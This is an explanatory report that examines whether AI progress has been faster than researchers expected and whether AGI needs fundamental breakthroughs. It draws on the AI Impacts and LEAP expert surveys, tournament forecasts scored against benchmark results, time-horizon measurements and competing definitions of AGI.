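# Is AI progress faster than expected, and does AGI need new breakthroughs? What researchers think and what the evidence shows

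## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the phrase first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. The term was once marginal in research but is now central to the industry. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

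It is common for people who work on AI to say that progress has been faster than expected. It is also common for them to say that AGI no longer depends on any fundamental new idea, because the techniques exist and only need to be combined and engineered well. People often make the two claims together and offer evidence for the first as if it supported the second. But the first claim compares progress with earlier predictions, and the second is about the work that remains, so a person can hold either without the other.

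### Speed and distance

An essay from late 2024, *AI is Racing Forward*, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving fast but still far from the other shore. It argues that researchers test AI on tasks that are easy to mark, such as passing the bar exam, and seldom on practising law. The easily marked tasks are also the easiest to train on, so observers see rapid gains on one part of human work and very little of the rest. The essay's examples of what AI cannot do are two years old, but its distinction between speed and distance does not depend on them. Thane Ruthenis made the same distinction in a September 2025 comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* by Zvi (2025). Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable" but was more confident than ever that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not scale to AGI.

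Conversely, a field can lack nothing fundamental and still move slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes how productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. That was a delay in using a technology, and the report notes that software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. Delays can also occur in building a technology, when parts that work well separately take years to work reliably together.

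Surprise at AI progress bears on the second claim only when the forecaster gave a reason for the forecast. If a researcher predicts that AI will fail at some task until somebody finds a new idea, and systems then succeed with methods already in use, the researcher was wrong that the task needed a new idea. A forecaster who only guessed too late a date learns little beyond the fact that progress was faster than expected.

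### How current systems work

Most of the argument concerns language models, programs that predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, a computer works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

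Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at tasks a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. Training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained largely in this way to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. This training works best on tasks that are easy to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* that models therefore perform at expert level in mathematics and coding but less well on work such as strategic decisions, whose effects take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to their cause.

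An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools, to reach a given goal. The software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, a memory, instructions and a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since the bare model no longer represents what people use. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model in a test then depends on its scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A system can also improve while the model inside it stays the same.

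Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, is the ability researchers most often describe as missing. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use the current conversation or notes in a memory store, but it does not get better at a job over several months as a new employee does.

Benchmarks and time horizons recur in this debate. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a human expert needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The nonprofit METR introduced the time horizon measure, using mainly software tasks.

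### What "faster than expected" requires

Nobody can check whether AI has moved faster than expected without knowing who did the expecting, what quantity they predicted and for which date.

For example, suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster predicts the best score any AI system will reach on a certain benchmark by the end of 2025. Her median is 50%, so she thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below that. Her 80% range runs from 35% to 65%, which leaves a one in ten chance of a score below the range and a one in ten chance of a score above it. The actual score is 78%, which is above her range, so progress was clearly faster than she expected. A colleague whose median was 85% could find the same score disappointing.

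A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If she made ten such forecasts and the results were independent, six or more would land above her ranges by chance only about once in 7,000 times. AI results usually aren't independent, since one strong new model can beat the forecasts on several benchmarks in the same week.

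The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a real forecast in this form. The panel regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported a model with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours.

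### Four routes to AGI

The second claim depends on what kind of work it would take to get from present systems to AGI. At least four kinds are possible, and people arguing about AGI regularly confuse them.

- Scaling is the use of more computing power, more data or a larger model, with methods that stay largely the same.
- Refinement makes an existing technique work better, for instance through cleaner training data or a cheaper variant of a known design. Researchers capture much of it as algorithmic efficiency: how little computing power a method needs to reach a given level of performance.
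- Integration joins techniques that already exist, such as language models, search, memory stores, tools and reinforcement learning, and refines them until they form one working system.
- A fundamental breakthrough is a new concept or method that the field did not have before and without which it could not reach the goal.

Published accounts often describe only the two ends of this list. AISI reports that some experts think continued scaling will be sufficient and others expect fundamental paradigm shifts. Sarma and colleagues call the choice between scaling and fundamentally new approaches "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting", but both of their camps include parts of the middle position. The camp that trusts current methods already counts on tool use and retrieval, which is integration, and the opposing camp includes people who expect only targeted improvements to present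 designs.

Someone can doubt that scaling is enough for AGI without believing that AGI needs new breakthroughs. For example, a model with fixed weights retains nothing from last week's work, and making it ten times larger doesn't change that. A person might conclude from this that scaling is not enough, but think that a searchable store of notes, together with regular retraining on those notes, would solve the problem. They may be wrong about that, but both techniques already exist. Doubts about scaling are therefore not evidence of a belief that breakthroughs are needed. This matters for interpreting the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), because its best-known question was about scaling.

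The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* takes the integration view and predicts that AGI will come through "scaled integration of proven techniques". *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It lists six problems for basic research: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six, but this is much harder to defend than the list.

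Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take a middle position. They sort advances into "business-as-usual" engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They expect business-as-usual engineering to fix most known weaknesses, including visual reasoning and hallucination (confident false statements). They think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

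Their middle category is hard to apply because people disagree about how to classify the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning and language models both existed before o1, so on the strict definition above, combining them was integration. *AI is Racing Forward* treats o1 as a breakthrough, on the grounds that its reasoning came from a new training approach rather than simply from scale. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which AGI needs several more advances of that size and the field produces one only every few years. A commenter on that post replied that the missing components might look no more like a breakthrough than putting a language model inside an agent loop. People can agree on the technical facts and still disagree about what counts as a breakthrough, so it is usually more informative to ask which component someone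 thinks is missing and whether a working version exists anywhere.

### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

What the field still lacks also depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts tests of human ability, divides cognition into ten areas and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

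That zero means different things under the two definitions. By the psychological standard, a system that cannot store new memories is not AGI, however useful it may be. Khoja and Hiscott call relying on a very long working memory instead a "contortion" that gives a false impression of the real ability. By the economic standard, a workaround is fine if the work gets done, so integration could be enough for OpenAI's AGI but not for the psychological kind. The economic standard is higher in another way, because it covers many professions, and a well-educated adult is not a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer at once. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI".

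The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel sets an even stricter test. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists; if that happens, the median year is 2050. Less than four months after that survey closed, Brockman announced "the AGI era". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he would be amazed if OpenAI's new model matched all human cognitive abilities. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued that AGI had arrived, because language models could do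 things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas sees generality as separate from level of intelligence, so an early model could be general without being very capable.

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2047. For full automation of labour, which covers every occupation instead of every task, it was 2116, as Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see what technical obstacle could explain the 69-year gap.

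### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys show what researchers believe and how far they disagree, but not who is right. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is a reason not to rely on any single survey question. Only forecasts that give a quantity and a date can directly test the first claim, and they provide almost no evidence about the second unless the forecaster also predicted what would be missing.

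The heads of AI laboratories have seen unpublished results, which gives their arguments on the second claim some weight. They also have a great deal of money at stake, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions. The technical record of past advances is less affected by these financial interests. It can show how often progress came from combining known methods and how often from a new one, but it is a guide to the future only if the remaining problems resemble those researchers have already solved. Measurements of where capability gains come from can separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods, but they can't capture an idea that nobody has had yet.

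Trials of agents in realistic work show which abilities are still weak. If an agent succeeds with existing methods, that particular task didn't need a new idea, but a failure is harder to interpret because either more engineering or a new idea might fix it.

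## Surveys of how fast researchers think the field is moving

AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its surveys show how expectations in the field changed. The combined forecast in 2022 gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060, and about fourteen months later, in October 2023, it gave an even chance by 2047. Sarma and colleagues cite this 13-year shift as part of their evidence that AGI forecasts have moved closer. The shift is good evidence that opinion in the field changed between the two surveys, but whether it also shows that progress surprised researchers depends on who answered, how the questions were worded and how AI Impacts combined thousands of answers into a single date.

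### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 round, they tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 18,500 email addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round went to a random half of the authors at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 people replied, or 17%.

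With response rates this low, the people who reply could hold different opinions from those who don't. The organisers' invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and in 2023 they paid respondents $50. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that a later survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%.

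Grace and her co-authors also looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, though citation counts made no significant difference to the HLMI dates that respondents predicted. The shortage of industry researchers is the bigger problem, because companies build the most capable systems.

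Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, so people with an agenda probably didn't drive the results. But it also means most of the forecasts are quick guesses. The organisers estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes.

### How the date moved

The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

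Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047, which may not be the date the median researcher would give.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices. Adamczewski's analysis of the same data combines the HLMI answers with those on full automation of labour. In that analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts disagree widely, with the middle half giving anything from 1% to 60% for 2048.

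The published forecasts from the three rounds are as follows.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 10% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was released in that time. The date for full automation was 26 years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. Both dates then moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the 10% date for HLMI was still two years later in 2023 than in 2016.

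The date from the 2023 survey was also not especially early by older standards. In a 2012–2013 poll of four groups of experts, the median respondent's date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence fell between 2040 and 2050. The two surveys polled different groups of people, so the comparison is loose.

The change from 2022 to 2023 is too large to be sampling noise. Among respondents to one version of the HLMI question, the average answer, with extreme answers trimmed, fell by about 12 years, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17 years. The four venues added in 2023 don't explain the change either, since their authors' HLMI dates differed from those of NeurIPS and ICML authors by only about three months.

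### Acceleration during a career

The surveys also asked about speed more directly. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and compared progress in the first and second halves of their time there. In 2023, 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half and 17% thought it had been faster in the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 67% and 10% in 2016.

Most researchers in all three rounds believed that their own area was speeding up. That doesn't mean they were surprised, since someone who had expected the acceleration would give the same answer as someone who hadn't. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so the typical comparison is between two periods of about two and a half years. The share reporting acceleration was also highest in 2016, well before the current boom, so the question doesn't seem to measure how fast the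 field is moving overall. Researchers may report acceleration because they tend to join areas that are about to speed up.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

Of the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, 21 received earlier dates and 11 later ones. The average date moved one year earlier, much less than the 13 years for HLMI. But of the 18 tasks that respondents had also assessed in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though researchers reported over the same period that their own areas were accelerating.

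AI has since reached several of the forecast milestones early. Respondents thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website with working payments from a specification, or fine-tune an open language model (train it further for a particular purpose) from a one-sentence instruction. Coding agents now do both. The 2023 respondents expected that by 2033 AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, and would find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software. AI systems have already done both.

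Respondents were most wrong about research mathematics. They expected it to take until after HLMI, and so after 2047, for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. That was about twenty years later than they expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house before it could solve such a problem, but electricians still do that work. They misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI as well as how soon it would do the hard ones.

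### Why the wording matters so much

The dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart in 2023. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups who answered them should have had similar opinions.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The automation question also came at the end of a series in which respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. A person who has just thought of the hardest job to automate would plausibly give a later date than one who is thinking about tasks in general. The most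 common type of job named in 2023 was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers.

Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the automation question contained the same instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so respondents were not asked to predict deployment. They may have overlooked the instruction.

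A subtler change in question format also had a large effect. Half of the respondents chose the years in which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years for the first group and within 34 years for the second. The AI Impacts headline date averages over both formats.

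In a third method, respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate in a straight line and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. It doesn't settle which of the two direct answers is better, because nobody knows how many areas of AI would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

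These effects make it very hard to know when researchers expect AGI. They matter less for measuring a change in opinion, because AI Impacts used the same wording and the same mix of formats each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date came forward by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for full automation, so the wording still affects the size of the change.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The published series therefore ends a year before the first reasoning models.

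More recent surveys have asked how fast researchers want AI to progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked which rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The two questions are too different to show a trend, and wanting AI to slow down doesn't mean that a researcher was surprised by its speed.

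Expectations for the next few years also vary by workplace. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see unreleased systems and use AI heavily, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and the survey can't separate these influences.

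### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has one advantage over the AI Impacts surveys because it questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run monthly surveys through 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists in the expert group. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, whose track records come from geopolitical questions rather than AI, and about 1,400 members of the public.

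The institute chose its experts for their standing, whereas AI Impacts invited every author it could reach. LEAP's members also spend more time on each survey, a median of 44 minutes according to the institute's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In the first three surveys, the institute found almost no difference between its four groups of experts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. This seems to contradict the popular idea that people in the industry expect much faster progress than economists do, but it shows little about opinion inside the leading laboratories, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

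LEAP asked its panelists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, to predict how important AI would be by 2040. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the ten levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

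The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their forecasts slightly. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

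Over the nine months, about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Those who made large changes were almost evenly split over the direction, even though they had all seen the same new models. The averages are consistent with mild surprise at how fast AI is advancing, but they could also reflect a new view of how quickly businesses will adopt it, since the scale measures impact on society.

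LEAP's median AGI date of 2050 comes from the same 2026 survey. It assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought was 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also thought recognition before 2100 was 80% likely, and their median year was 2047.

Removing the condition makes the forecast later. Someone who held both median views would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three-quarters of 80%). The chance would reach 50% between those dates, probably in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people. The 2026 survey was also the first in which LEAP asked the question, so it can't show whether opinion had changed.

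LEAP has since run at least two more surveys. The ninth, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The tenth, the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits such as longer lives.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The institute initially misdescribed one of LEAP's first results. It had asked the panelists about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid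 scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. A scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true, so a panelist in 2030 might reasonably choose the rapid scenario even if AI had not cured any cancers.

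The post's author later identified a deeper problem, which is that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election model may predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. In the same way, experts with very different beliefs could all have answered 23%:

- One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so gives it almost no chance of being the majority's choice.
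- Another sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.
- A third sees a 40% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 60% chance that only 5% will.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. A forum user called titotal also pressed for the change and published a full explanation of the error. The original version looked like a direct estimate of how likely very fast progress was, which the survey does not contain.

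The repeated impact question doesn't have this flaw, because respondents gave a probability for each level. The AGI question depends on the panel's future opinion, but respondents gave the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability.

### When a changed forecast means surprise

Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecasts. If they knew that by next year they would predict an earlier date for AGI, they would have reason to predict an earlier date now. So when a group's median date moves 13 years earlier in little more than a year, its members have probably learned something they did not expect.

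Researchers may, however, have changed their forecasts for reasons other than the speed of progress. A researcher could see the test results she had predicted and still forecast an earlier date for AGI because she had become convinced that existing methods would be enough, or because colleagues she respects had changed their forecasts. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation all came between their two surveys. The survey can't show how much each contributed to the change in forecasts.

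A researcher can also be surprised by progress without changing her AGI date. For example, better results in mathematics may astonish her, but she may think that continual learning is the main obstacle. Near-term expectations and AGI dates are less closely connected than they seem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as accurately as those who expected HLMI later.

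A group that brings its date forward in survey after survey is repeatedly underestimating progress and failing to correct for it, so several shifts in the same direction would be stronger evidence than one. The AI Impacts series does not show this pattern, because the HLMI date hardly moved before 2022 and the date for full automation at first moved later. LEAP could detect such a pattern by 2028, since it follows the same people.

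The 2023 survey therefore supports only the conclusion that researchers as a group thought human-level AI was closer than they had a year before. It can't show that their earlier forecasts were too slow, because 2047 and 2060 are both still far off. Testing that requires predictions whose dates have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked such predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

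## Forecasts checked against results

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months predicting developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, they had an incentive to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved others' predictions. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

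The Forecasting Research Institute published the first scores in September 2025, when it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The probabilities below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are those each group had given to what happened.

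| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four. The figures for AI experts may come from very few people, because the tournament's experts worked in several fields. For example, only five AI experts answered a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. They put the chance at 9%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters.

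The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts in both fields, so they were less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology.

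Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend line. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such algorithms, so the result doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

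Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest on the platform Hypermind to forecast AI benchmark scores. The forecast was that the best MATH score by June 2022 would be about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. A participant in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later cited the contest as a sign of how fast AI was improving at mathematics. But progress was slower than forecast on another of the contest's benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers withstand deliberate manipulation.

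### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%.

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

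- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- AI experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both scores are very poor, but events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% still happen about once in 43 cases. Luck also played some part in this result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both models solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If one more of the six had been difficult, both models could have missed gold, which would have given the superforecasters a score of 0.0005 instead of 0.95.

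The same people's forecasts of the benchmark results were also too low, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, although the three scores are not independent.

Forecasters with more recent information did much better. In August 2024, shortly after a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard, the site Metaculus opened the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). The median of 21 forecasters was December 2025, only five months after the unreleased models succeeded. The two events are not quite the same, because the question required a publicly available model.

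### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

One of LEAP's forecasts was out of date within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* makes this look less dramatic. The set contained only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant that the best model would solve about two. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, and by the commenter's count GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI could solve. But Todd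 gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight of the 15, which is hard to attribute to a small test set.

LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath, a much larger set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, was also far too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030. Only 23% expected 90% or more by then. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a panel member, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and describes that forecast as more bullish than most.

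The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI predictions of real events with those superforecasters made in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched the 2024 baseline. The panel's forecasts were for beating that baseline, so even the superforecasters' date may turn out to be only slightly late.

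The time-horizon forecast has held up better. In May, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, still below the 3.4 hours that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had predicted for the end of 2026. The median superforecaster had predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. But in less than three weeks, AI had covered almost nine-tenths of the growth that experts expected by the end of the year, measured in doublings from the starting point of 1.5 hours.

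This suggests that the year-end forecast will be too low, but it hasn't come due. It may also be hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure.

The panel's longer forecast looks more doubtful. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the May result.

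### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In a survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them. The respondents included 277 experts (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040.

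OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the survey. The early date is more surprising than the event itself, which had a forecast chance of 20% by the end of 2030. If that 20% is spread evenly over the period, the chance for the first year is only about 4%.

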